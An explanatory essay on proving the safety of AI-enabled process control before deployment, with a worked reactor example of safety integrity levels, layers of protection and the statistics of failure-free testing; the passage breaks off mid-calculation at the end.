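# Autonomous safety control and the demand that AI-enabled control be shown to be safe before deployment

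## Control, safety functions and what it means to show that a system is safe

Autonomous safety control is the use of software to run dangerous equipment, and to bring it to a safe state when something goes wrong, with little or no human help. It is part of functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protection that must work when needed, such as a valve that must close or a brake that must engage. Engineers in chemicals, aviation, rail and nuclear power have methods for showing, before start-up, that such protection fails rarely enough. They developed these methods for hardware and hand-written programs, but some plants now use software that learns from data. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese supplier of process-control systems, announced that several AI agents were directly controlling the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

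How much anyone must prove about an arrangement like Fadhili depends mainly on whether the software runs the process or protects people from it.

### Control and protection in one reactor

Consider a chemical reactor, purely as an illustration, with round numbers invented for the purpose. The reaction gives off heat inside a closed vessel. A controller reads the temperature and pressure and adjusts the feed and the cooling water so that the product comes out right. If the pressure climbs too far anyway, three things stand between the plant and a burst vessel:

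- an alarm sounds, and an operator cuts the feed;
- an automatic high-pressure shutdown closes the feed valve;
- a relief valve opens and vents the contents to a safe place.

The controller performs a control function. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes control as keeping the plant within its normal operating limits, and protection as dealing with excursions towards the wider safe operating limits. The shutdown performs a safety function, which the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), defines as a function intended to achieve or maintain a safe state in respect of a specific hazardous event. Because the definition requires a specific event, "keep the reactor safe" is too vague to count, but an engineer can specify and test "close the feed valve when the pressure passes this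 value".

Faults in the two kinds of function also become apparent in different ways. A controller runs continuously, so many of its faults soon show up as bad product or a drifting temperature. A shutdown system may sit idle for years, and a stuck valve can stay hidden until someone tests it or rising pressure requires a shutdown.

In process plants, the automatic shutdown is a safety instrumented system. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) gives the example of a pressure vessel, where pressure sensors feed a programmable safety controller that applies an if-then rule and closes a valve. This hardware is separate from the ordinary controller because a faulty pressure gauge shared by both could lead the controller to overpressure the vessel and keep the shutdown system from detecting the rise. HSE therefore asks for sufficient independence between the two,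 and its guidance applies the same concern to shared power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance staff.

### How often protection may fail

A demand is an event that requires a safety function to act, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the function then fails to act. Engineers sort the required dependability into four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) reproduce the bands below from IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*.

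| Level | Low-demand function: probability of failure on demand | Continuous function: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each level is ten times stricter than the one before. The first column of figures applies to functions that face a demand no more than once a year, like the reactor's shutdown. A continuous function keeps the process safe as part of normal running, so engineers rate it by the hour because there are no separate demands to count. The standard permits either measure for functions that fall between these two, which face more than one demand a year but do not run continuously.

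Now the reactor. Suppose the controller causes 0.1 demands a year, one every ten years on average. The operator fails to respond 1 time in 10 and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. Without the automatic shutdown, the vessel would rupture at a rate of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year,

or once in 10,000 years. Suppose also that the tolerable rate is 0.000002 a year, once in 500,000 years. The shutdown has to close the gap, so its probability of failure on demand can be at most

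0.000002 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.02.

It may fail 2 times in 100, which falls in the SIL 1 band.

Practitioners call this a layer of protection analysis, and the made-up inputs are close to the ones they use. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, works through a vessel that can overfill, with the same 0.1 a year for the control loop, 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm and 0.01 for a relief valve. He finds that the vessel needs a shutdown that fails no more than about 8 times in 1,000, which is SIL 2. HSE likewise takes 1 in 10 as the typical failure probability for an operator, and allows 1 in 100 only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. In this analysis the operator counts as part of the safety system, with a failure probability like any other part.

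The multiplication holds only if the layers fail independently. In Beedle's example, the high-level alarm comes from the same control loop whose failure starts the problem, so he gives the operator no credit in that scenario. The reactor's alarm needs its own sensor for the 1 in 10 figure to apply.

Beedle doubts that the controller's figure of 0.1 dangerous failures a year matches experience, because a site with 200 control loops would then see one every couple of weeks. But HSE treats any control system as safety-related once somebody claims a failure rate for it below 10⁻⁵ an hour, or roughly 0.1 a year, in order to demonstrate tolerable risk. So even if a company believes that its new controller, learned or otherwise, upsets the plant far less often than the old one, it can't use a lower rate in the calculation without taking on the proof that a safety function requires.

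### Where the tolerable rate comes from

The answer also depends on the tolerable rate, which cannot be determined by measuring the reactor. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that society or a regulator accepts in a given context. The US National Academies' committee report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes setting that level as a joint task for engineers, companies, regulators and the public, and notes that it differs for the same aircraft in civil and military use. The Wright brothers, for example, accepted risks that no airline passenger would accept today.

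According to Beedle's summary of the criteria published by HSE, the British regulator, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for the most exposed worker is intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular the regulator has since withdrawn, states that risks between these limits are tolerable only if companies assess them properly, keep them as low as reasonably practicable and review them periodically.

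Those limits cover everything that might kill a given worker, but the reactor calculation covers only one way that one vessel could burst, so a company has to convert the limits into a target for a single event. Beedle finds that these targets usually fall between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. His vessel needs a SIL 2 shutdown at the strictest of those targets and a SIL 1 shutdown at a target ten times looser, even though the plant and its hazards are unchanged. A SIL is therefore the result of a calculation that includes a social judgement, and can't be read as a general measure of how good a piece of equipment is.

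### Degrees of autonomy

Decisions can be handed to software by degrees, and the simplest is to have the software give advice. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that AI models recommend operating conditions within seconds for live chemical plants at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, and that operators review the recommendations before adjusting anything. The owner, Evonik Oxeno, is also developing automatic transfer of the results to the control system. That would hand more of the decision to the models, possibly without any change to the models themselves.

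Under supervised control, the software moves the valves itself while a person watches and can take over. Aramco's Fadhili gas plant seems to fit this description. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, the agents act directly on the process, and operators report far fewer manual interventions.

At the far end, control and safety functions both run without human involvement. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, presents a scale from 0 to 5 drawn up by WIB and NAMUR, two associations of plant operators, and sketches how a chemical company might move up it. At level 2, operators monitor the process and intervene when they need to. At level 3, model-based control predicts deviations. At level 4, software recognises whether the plant is starting up, running or shutting down, and responds accordingly.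 At level 5, it switches to back-up sensors or another control mode when instruments fail, and keeps the plant going until the next planned shutdown. Deciding whether to keep running a plant with a broken sensor has obvious safety consequences, and at level 5 software makes that decision.

Other industries define different levels of autonomy. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has three, in which AI assists people, collaborates with them or operates autonomously. Gamer and Isaksson, in *Autonomous systems*, propose six for industrial equipment, and their distinction between levels 2 and 3 is the most useful in any of these schemes. A human remains in active control up to level 2, but from level 3 has at most a passive role, perhaps confirming a proposed solution or standing by as a fallback.

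A degree of autonomy describes whether a person or the system acts, while a safety integrity level limits how often the action may fail. The reactor's relief valve and shutdown already work with no person in the loop, and nobody finds that alarming, because an engineer can write down in advance everything these functions are supposed to do.

### Where learned software enters

An engineer cannot do that in the same way with a learned component. Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters, sometimes billions of them, to reduce its errors on a set of examples or, in reinforcement learning, to increase a reward through trial and error. The final parameters determine how the model behaves, and good results in training do not guarantee good results on new inputs.

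ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers three places where such software can enter:

- inside a safety function;
- in control of equipment that conventional, non-AI safety functions guard;
- as a tool that people use to design and develop safety functions.

In the reactor, the first would mean replacing the shutdown's simple pressure rule with a model that uses many readings to detect whether a runaway reaction has begun. The model might detect a runaway earlier, but it might also miss one that the pressure rule would have caught, and the shutdown's probability of failure on demand would now depend on a trained model. Myklebust and colleagues expect AI inside a safety instrumented function only in rare cases.

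The second arrangement leaves the shutdown and relief valve unchanged and uses the learned component as the controller. Fadhili uses this arrangement. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator of the plant and evaluated their reliability there. It then connected them to the existing control system to use the plant's own safety functions, as Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes. Engineer Live adds that the plant's interlocks, which block hazardous control actions, stayed intact.

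The third use keeps AI out of the running plant. Myklebust and colleagues suggest using it to find conflicting assumptions in a hazard analysis, or to turn a safety specification into a form other programs can read. The danger is less direct, but if the tool drops the reactor's runaway scenario from the analysis and no one notices, the company may build a shutdown that works reliably but responds to the wrong event.

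### Demonstrably safe

A system is demonstrably safe when the people responsible for it can show, before they expose anyone to it, that its risk is below the tolerable level in a stated operating domain. They must also state how confident they are in that result and base it on evidence that others can check.

The opening condition uses safety in its ordinary engineering sense. The National Academies committee considers a system safe once its risk is below the tolerable level. It calls the idea that a system is simply safe or unsafe a misconception, since every system carries some risk. For the reactor, a tolerable risk means fewer than 0.000002 ruptures a year.

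The operating domain is the set of conditions under which the claim holds. The reactor's figures apply only to a certain recipe and range of feeds, and a new catalyst that makes the reaction run hotter could invalidate all of them. The domain is harder to define for a learned component. The committee notes that developers often train on data collected for another purpose, and that it is difficult even to define what the data cover when the inputs are high-dimensional, such as video.

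Confidence is about how strongly the evidence supports the claimed failure rate. A shutdown system that fails 1 time in 10 would still work ten times in a row about a third of the time, so ten successes are weak evidence of a lower failure rate. An outside assessor should also be able to redo the calculation and inspect the test records. Companies in many industries assemble this evidence into a structured argument called a safety case. The last condition, on timing, requires the failure rate to be established before deployment rather than from casualties afterwards.

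A system can be safe without having been shown to be safe, and it can be unsafe despite a demonstration that it is safe. Suppose two copies of the reactor have shutdowns that each fail 1 time in 100, but one plant has years of test records and the other has lost its files. The two are equally safe, but only the first plant can demonstrate it. A shutdown can also have a flawless SIL 1 calculation and still leave the vessel unprotected because its feed valve has gummed up since the last test.

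Learned components make it harder to show that a system is safe. ISO/IEC consider that developers can demonstrate a model's compatibility with safety requirements when a known scientific relationship links its inputs to its outputs. Without such a relationship, the model may be neither transparent nor complete, and compatibility is hard to demonstrate even if the model behaves well. A component that keeps learning in service adds another difficulty, because its behaviour moves away from what the engineers tested.

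Announcements about autonomous plants tend not to make this distinction. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports that the petrochemical company Borouge and the automation supplier Honeywell completed a proof of concept for AI-powered autonomous operations in a live production environment in Abu Dhabi. A Honeywell executive said it demonstrated how companies can deploy such operations safely. The published figures are potential gains of up to 20 percent in efficiency, 20 percent less downtime and operating costs up to 15 percent lower. The plant may well be safe, but none of these figures is a rate of dangerous failures, and an outsider could not use them to supply any term in the reactor calculation. The National Academies committee complains more broadly that machine-learning researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without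 examining all the risks, and that systems have already reached the public without anyone ensuring that they had the properties needed to keep people safe.

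## Why more autonomy requires more proof

A plant can become more autonomous without becoming more dangerous. But when a company removes a person from the control loop or adds a learned component, it loses something the old safety calculation was based on, and it has to compensate with more evidence about the system that remains. In the reactor example, removing the operator requires a factor of ten more evidence, and using a learned controller may require another factor of ten.

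### Taking the operator out

With an operator who responded correctly to nine alarms in ten, the reactor's automatic shutdown could fail 2 times in 100. Suppose the company now runs the unit unattended. Nobody answers the alarm, so the operator's factor of 0.1 drops out, and without the shutdown the vessel would rupture at a rate of

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year.

The tolerable rate hasn't moved, so the shutdown's probability of failure on demand can be at most

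0.000002 ÷ 0.001 = 0.002.

That is 2 times in 1,000, which falls in the SIL 2 band.

This assumes that the operator was that good. Experiments are needed to show how well people supervise automation, but if the operator had missed half the alarms, the old plant would have been running at five times its tolerable rate all along.

Operators also contribute to safety in ways that no calculation counts. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues observe in *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) that people are good at pursuing goals that nobody has fully defined, such as driving from York to London, and fill in the details on the way. An autonomous system has to fill in those details without a person's understanding of the context. An operator who knows that a contractor is working on the cooling line today might cut the feed before any alarm sounds. The reactor calculation never counted such actions, so it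 also leaves out their loss when a machine takes over.

McDermid and colleagues accept that autonomous systems can be safe, and cite London's Docklands Light Railway, which has a good safety record. Physical barriers restrict access to the tracks, and signalling controls the traffic, so the trains encounter far fewer unexpected situations than a car does.

### A demand rate that nobody has measured

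The SIL 2 result still assumes 0.1 demands a year, the figure for an ordinary control loop. The figure for a learned controller is unknown until someone measures it. Mathematicians can derive limits on a trained model's errors on new inputs, but the National Academies committee notes that those limits depend on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

Suppose the company runs a trial, and the results support a claim of no more than one demand a year. The controller may be much better than that, but the trial was too short to tell. (How long it would have to be is the subject of the next section.) The shutdown's limit becomes

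0.000002 ÷ (1 × 0.01) = 0.0002,

or 2 times in 10,000, which is SIL 3. The move from SIL 2 to SIL 3 comes entirely from ignorance about the controller. The table gives the same calculation for other combinations.

| Response to the alarm | Demands a year that the evidence supports | Shutdown may fail at most | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0.1 | 2 in 100 | SIL 1 |
| Nobody | 0.1 | 2 in 1,000 | SIL 2 |
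| Nobody | 1 | 2 in 10,000 | SIL 3 |
| Operator | 1 | 2 in 1,000 | SIL 2 |
| Nobody | 0.01 | 2 in 100 | SIL 1 |

The last row is the commercially attractive one. If the learned controller upsets the plant only once in a hundred years, the company can do without the operator and keep its old SIL 1 shutdown. But IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the process industry, doesn't let the company just assume that rate. Under clause 8.2.2 (IEC, 2003), the dangerous failure rate of an ordinary control system that does not conform to the standard "shall not be assumed to be better than" 10⁻⁵ an hour, or roughly 0.1 a year.

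The limit is still in force and remains unpopular. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, from a process-safety consultancy, calls clause 8.2.2 probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard, and explains how claiming too low a failure rate turns a control loop into a SIL 1 safety-critical controller. The failure rate hoped for in the reactor example, 0.01 a year, is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which lies in the SIL 1 band for continuous functions. To use that figure, the company would have to develop and verify the learned controller as a safety function.

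The clause sets 0.1 demands a year as the lowest rate a company may assume, but not every new controller qualifies for that rate. A company with evidence for one demand a year has to use one. IEC also requires the shutdown's specification to list the assumed sources of demand and their rate, so changing the controller means revisiting that specification even if the shutdown itself hasn't changed.

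A company might try to recover the missing factor of ten by having the control system respond to the alarm instead of the operator, but IEC also limits the risk reduction it can claim for an ordinary control system used as a layer of protection to less than 10. The clause includes a cautionary note that part of the same system may have started the event, which may well be the case in the reactor. If the controller drove the pressure up because its estimate of the reaction was wrong, it is unlikely to detect the error, and I see no way to justify giving it any credit in that scenario.

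### Requirements made of examples

Besides establishing a failure rate, the company must show that the function does the right thing. A tester can check this only if someone has written down what the function should do. For a conventional shutdown, IEC requires a specification that covers the measurements and trip points, the output actions, the response time and the safe state. The tester can push the pressure signal past the trip point, time the valve and compare the result with the specification.

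According to the National Academies committee, the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples. Suppose the reactor's controller learned from two years of operating records. If the cooling water never failed during a change of feed in that time, the records contain no example of what the controller should do in that case. An assessor can confirm that the model reproduces the records, but the model may do so for the wrong reason. If the plant ran its hottest batches in summer, the model may have tied its cooling response to the season rather than the heat of the reaction. The committee wants developers to test for such spurious correlations, and to specify how much training data a component needs and how the data must vary.

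*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, traces the difficulty to the way engineers usually argue for safety. They prove that a system behaves deterministically and that its behaviour is safe across all its functions. Determinism is probably the lesser problem, since a model with frozen parameters can give the same output for the same input every time. Proving safety across all functions is harder because nobody has a complete list of a learned component's functions.

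A learned controller is easier to test in a reactor than on a street because a reactor has physical limits. "Keep the temperature below this value" is a written requirement that anyone can test the controller against, whereas "don't hit anyone" depends on first recognising a person. But a limit only rules out certain outcomes. It doesn't describe what the controller will do along the way, and a tester still has to decide which of the countless combinations of feed, temperature and cooling to try.

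### Errors that get past two layers

The reactor calculation holds only if its layers fail independently. IEC requires assessing causes that could disable several layers at once, or a layer and the control system together. One of its examples is plugging, where the same deposit might block both a relief valve and a sensor.

Even a small overlap between the causes of controller and shutdown failures can sharply raise the risk of an accident. Suppose that, in the unattended reactor with its SIL 2 shutdown, 1 in 100 of the controller's demands on the shutdown comes from a cause that also disables the shutdown. The shutdown then fails in about 12 demands per 1,000 instead of 2, and the vessel ruptures at six times the tolerable rate. A better valve would barely help, since 10 of those 12 failures come from the shared cause rather than the valve.

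Learned components create new ways for this to happen. If a company trains both the controller and a runaway detector on data from one simulator, both may fail on any reaction that the simulator gets wrong. Keeping the old interlocks, as the Fadhili plant did, avoids that overlap but doesn't remove every dependence. Engineers chose the shutdown's response time by assuming how fast the pressure can rise, and a controller that runs the reactor closer to its limits, or changes the feed more abruptly, may leave less time than they assumed.

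### Conditions that change after approval

Catalysts age, heat exchangers foul and suppliers change their feedstock. These changes affect conventional controllers too, but an engineer can usually work out which settings depend on the catalyst. It is hard to tell under what conditions a learned controller will stop working reliably.

Some of the evidence that a system is safe can't be gathered before it is approved. The National Academies committee explains that methods for detecting unfamiliar conditions are valid only if the training data already vary in every important way that future conditions will, and nobody can check this before deployment. McDermid and colleagues think it is unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay within its intended operating domain. They ask developers to plan for when it leaves, including cases where handing control back to a person would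 be impracticable or unethical.

*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports a remedy from Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee. He wants an "outer loop" that detects novelties, after which people and software collect more data, then retrain and revalidate the system. The reactor company would then have to prove safety again after each retraining. Retraining changes the controller, so the company can't reuse the old demand rate without some reason to think it still applies.

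### 97.0 percent and one in a billion

The National Academies committee also reported that "today's best-performing" vision algorithm correctly classifies 97.0 percent of images on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. That is an error rate of 3 percent, while the committee describes one in a billion as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. It concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

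The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison is a poor guide to the size of the gap. The committee takes its 97.0 percent from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), and the figure is not today's best. *EfficientNet* reports a top-1 accuracy of 84.3 percent, meaning that the model's first answer was right for that share of the images. The 97.0 is presumably the more lenient top-5 score, which counts an image as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. Elsewhere the committee makes the same comparison with 95 percent.

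A bigger problem is that the units differ. The 97.0 percent is a rate per image, while one in a billion is normally a rate per hour. HSE's *Control systems* gives 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour as the lowest rate that anyone can claim for a high-integrity protective system. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the aviation figure to an objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If about 100 different failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, each one is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion per hour.

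Comparing the two requires converting errors per image into errors per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and at a 3 percent error rate the model would misclassify 1,080 of them. If every mistake were dangerous, the system would be about a trillion times worse than the target. But most mistakes are harmless, and the camera captures many images of the same pedestrian. Suppose the car hits her only if the model misses her in six consecutive images. If the misses were independent, the chance would be 0.03⁶, or about 0.7 in a billion per encounter, which looks close to the target. But they aren't independent, because the low sun or odd clothing that hid her in one image is still there in the next. The real gap lies somewhere between these extremes, and an ImageNet score isn't enough to determine where.

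The committee's Finding S-3 is more useful because it doesn't depend on the 97.0 percent. The committee found that today's learned components don't meet the standards for safety-critical use, because their statistical assumptions give too little weight to rare events and because nobody can guarantee that they will perform equally well in all operating conditions. In the reactor, the rare events are those that burst the vessel. The committee calls for redesigned components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating domain. But it also accepts that learned components will never be perfect, and wants engineers to design systems that meet the target even though the components don't, for instance by adding radar to a camera. The second approach seems more promising, since the reactor's relief valve already does something similar for its controller.

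Finding S-1 states that the machine-learning and safety-engineering communities must reconcile their different methods, standards and cultures. Frueh quotes Dietterich as saying that the machine-learning community has generally cared about average accuracy and the safety-engineering community about the worst case. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, adds that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a given level of safety, while machine-learning researchers want a model that works everywhere. A developer can therefore have excellent average results and still have no figure for the reactor's demand rate.

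### The cost of waiting

People who favour earlier deployment compare the learned system with the people and systems now in control, rather than with the standard of proof discussed so far. Operators miss alarms, existing controllers fail, and drivers do much worse. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts the American road toll at about 30,000 deaths and more than 2 million injuries a year, mostly from human error, and warns that perfection may be unattainable.

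In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled road deaths under a policy that allows automated vehicles once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and under stricter policies that wait until the vehicles are 75 or 90 percent safer. In the long term, waiting did not lead to fewer deaths under any of the conditions they explored. The totals were comparable at best, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* puts the number of scenarios at 500 and explains that earlier deployment can save lives because vehicles that reach the road sooner also improve sooner.

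This argument is serious, and a regulator who ignores it may cause deaths that nobody will trace to the delay. Its strength depends on how dangerous the present arrangement is. The reactor already meets its target of one rupture in 500,000 years. Suppose the company keeps the operator and the shutdown, and installs a controller that causes a tenth as many demands. Each year of waiting then adds an expected 0.0000018 ruptures, or about one per 550,000 years of waiting. Road crashes kill tens of thousands of people a year, so the same delay could matter enormously there.

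Critics can also ask how anyone knows that the vehicles are 10 percent safer, since the RAND model takes that figure as an input. RAND's press release *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) cites earlier research which found that road testing can't practically prove a vehicle's safety before deployment, because the driving would take decades or longer. Road testing alone therefore couldn't have shown that a vehicle met even the permissive policy's condition. The rate of later improvement is uncertain too. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online tool that lets users build their own scenarios, describes the forces behind such projections as "deeply uncertain". Using 500 scenarios is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but a result that holds across many of them still depends on the assumptions they share.

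Automation can also reduce total harm while changing who gets hurt. If automated cars prevented a thousand deaths among drunk drivers and caused a hundred among pedestrians, total deaths would fall, but the pedestrians would have good reason to object. A plant's owner collects the savings from running it unattended, while workers and neighbours bear the risk. McDermid and colleagues include fairness, along with benefits, harms and human autonomy, among the principles that should influence what counts as acceptably safe.

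A hundred reactors that run the same model also share its flaws, whereas a hundred human operators make different mistakes on different days. If one supplier changes a feedstock for all the reactors, they may all go wrong in the same week. The average number of demands could be the same in both cases, but demands that arrive together are much harder to survive. Sharing a model also favours early deployment, because one correction can repair the whole fleet, which is part of how vehicles could improve so quickly. Which effect matters more depends on whether the company discovers the flaw through a near miss or a disaster.

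### Exposure in stages

The two sides are closer than they may seem. Kalra and Groves still want vehicles to be safer than the average driver before consumers can use them, and the National Academies committee accepts that no system is free of risk. Both positions leave room for exposing people to a new system in stages, under limits that keep its early mistakes small. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) ask how policies could encourage rapid learning, and how to trade smaller short-term risks for larger long-term gains. The committee notes that carmakers already switch off automated features in higher-risk situations. The IET recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences can be severe, and wants AI used only in settings where it has been validated.

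For the reactor, a staged plan follows from the table above. The company fits a SIL 2 shutdown and keeps the operator while it measures the learned controller on one recipe. During this stage, the plan can tolerate up to one demand a year from the controller. The company can remove the operator and keep the same SIL 2 shutdown only if the record supports a rate of 0.1 a year. The plan depends on the operator catching nine in ten errors from a controller that seldom makes any, and on a record long enough to distinguish 0.1 demands a year from one.

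## What failure-free testing and operating records can show

The staged plan for the reactor requires a record long enough to distinguish 0.1 demands a year from one demand a year. A short calculation gives that length, and the same calculation also applies to a fleet of driverless taxis.

### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a shutdown system fails with probability p at each demand. It gets through one demand with probability 1 − p, and through n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes and no failures, testers can reject any value of p that would have made such a run very unlikely. By convention they set the threshold at 5 percent and reject every p for which

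(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05.

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. The boundary therefore lies where np = 3, and the testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that

p < 3/n.

If equipment runs continuously and its failures occur at random and at a constant rate, a time t without failure is evidence that the rate is below 3/t. The table shows both versions applied to the reactor and to the one-in-a-billion figure from aviation.

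| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Shutdown fails less than 2 times in 100 | about 150 demands |
| Shutdown fails less than 2 times in 1,000 | about 1,500 demands |
| Shutdown fails less than 2 times in 10,000 | about 15,000 demands |
| Controller causes less than 1 demand a year | 3 years |
| Controller causes less than 0.1 demands a year | 30 years |
| Controller causes less than 0.01 demands a year | 300 years |
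| Less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours | about 340,000 years |

An engineer can test the shutdown's logic on 1,500 demands in about a day by feeding it simulated pressure signals at one a minute. The reactor, with one demand every ten years, would take 15,000 years to produce that many. The valve needs separate tests. Evidence for the controller takes longer to gather because only time spent running a real reaction counts. Three failure-free years would support a claim of one demand a year, but the company needs thirty before it can remove the operator. Thirty identical reactors could provide those thirty years of operation in one year, provided they all run the same software on the same recipe.

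A good controller can still fail this trial. One that upsets the reactor on average exactly once in ten years has only a 5 percent chance of completing thirty years without a demand, and one that is ten times better still has a 26 percent chance of causing at least one. A single demand raises the limit from 3/t to about 4.7/t, so the trial would have to last 47 years instead of 30. A developer should therefore aim for a rate well below the one it wants to claim.

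The tests must also be independent and realistic. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, sending it one pressure ramp 1,500 times counts as one test. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) adds that the test cases must be statistically representative of what the system will meet in service. For a learned runaway detector, that means knowing how often each kind of runaway occurs, and plants have had few runaways from which to estimate those rates.

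### One failure in a billion hours

The target in the last row of the table is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of suffering at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so an airline could hardly accept a much higher risk from any one of them. However, nobody can confirm by testing that a system meets the target.

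In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli show how impractical it is to confirm by testing that a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy of such a system would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testing ten copies at once would cut the average wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would cut it to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

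They also examined a less demanding method, in which programmers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Even if this trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the flight requirement, and the last would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

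Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in data from a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing each one improves the program's reliability less.

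### An even chance of another run as long

A confidence limit doesn't tell a plant manager how long a good run will last. Littlewood and Strigini answer that question with Bayesian statistics, which treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, and who has seen a time t₀ without failure, the chance of a further time t without failure is

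t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the result is one half, so after three failure-free years at the reactor, this observer should give only even odds on another three. The observer can be 95 percent sure of no failures for only one-nineteenth as long, or about two months. An observer who wants even odds on a billion failure-free hours must first see a billion hours without failure.

The authors accept that people can disagree about how to represent a complete lack of information. But they found that classical statistics generally give results within a factor of ten of theirs, and the shortfall is many times larger than that. They attribute the shortfall to a shortage of evidence and don't expect better mathematics to make up for it.

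They suggest avoiding the problem by designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such dependable software. They cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which no one could assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. The reactor's relief valve likewise reduces how dependable the shutdown must be, so the shutdown needs only 1,500 failure-free demands.

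### Why extra versions do not multiply out

Developers can also have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority answer. Butler and Finelli consider three versions, each of which gives a wrong answer once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, two or more will be wrong together about 3 times in a trillion. A system that executes once a second would then fail with a probability of about 1 in 100 million per hour, and testers would only need to measure a rate of one in a million for each version. Without independence, the hourly probability of failure could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

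Testing the versions together doesn't easily reveal whether they fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would coincide about once in 10 billion hours. Even if joint failures were a thousand times more frequent than that, a century of testing would most likely produce none.

Experiments on less reliable programs have produced many joint failures. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and that the experimenters could reject independence with 99 percent confidence.

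Programmers may make similar mistakes, but Littlewood and Strigini describe another reason versions fail together, which applies even if the teams have nothing in common. Some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 input in 100 is hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 input in a million, but they actually do so on 1 in 10,000. Adding the second version still helps, but it reduces failures by a factor of ten, rather than the factor of a thousand that multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. Learned components probably have the same weakness, because a situation that is rare in one company's training data is likely to be rare in another's.

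### Adding what engineers already believe

Engineers usually start out knowing how a system was designed and how similar systems have performed, and it seems wasteful to ignore this knowledge. Bayesian statistics can include it, but the usual method requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend such a detailed opinion.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and their colleagues developed later, requires only one limited statement of belief from the engineer. It then uses the least favourable probability distribution consistent with that statement.

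The reactor's SIL 2 shutdown may fail at most 2 times in 1,000. Suppose that, before any tests, the engineer can justify being 90 percent sure that it fails no more than 2 times in 10,000, which is ten times better than required. The least favourable case puts the whole 90 percent at exactly 2 in 10,000. It puts the other 10 percent just above 2 in 1,000, because tests are least likely to expose a bad system when it barely misses the target.

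Now suppose 415 demands pass without a failure. The better system would manage this with probability 0.92 and the worse one with probability 0.44. The engineer's confidence that the shutdown meets its target becomes

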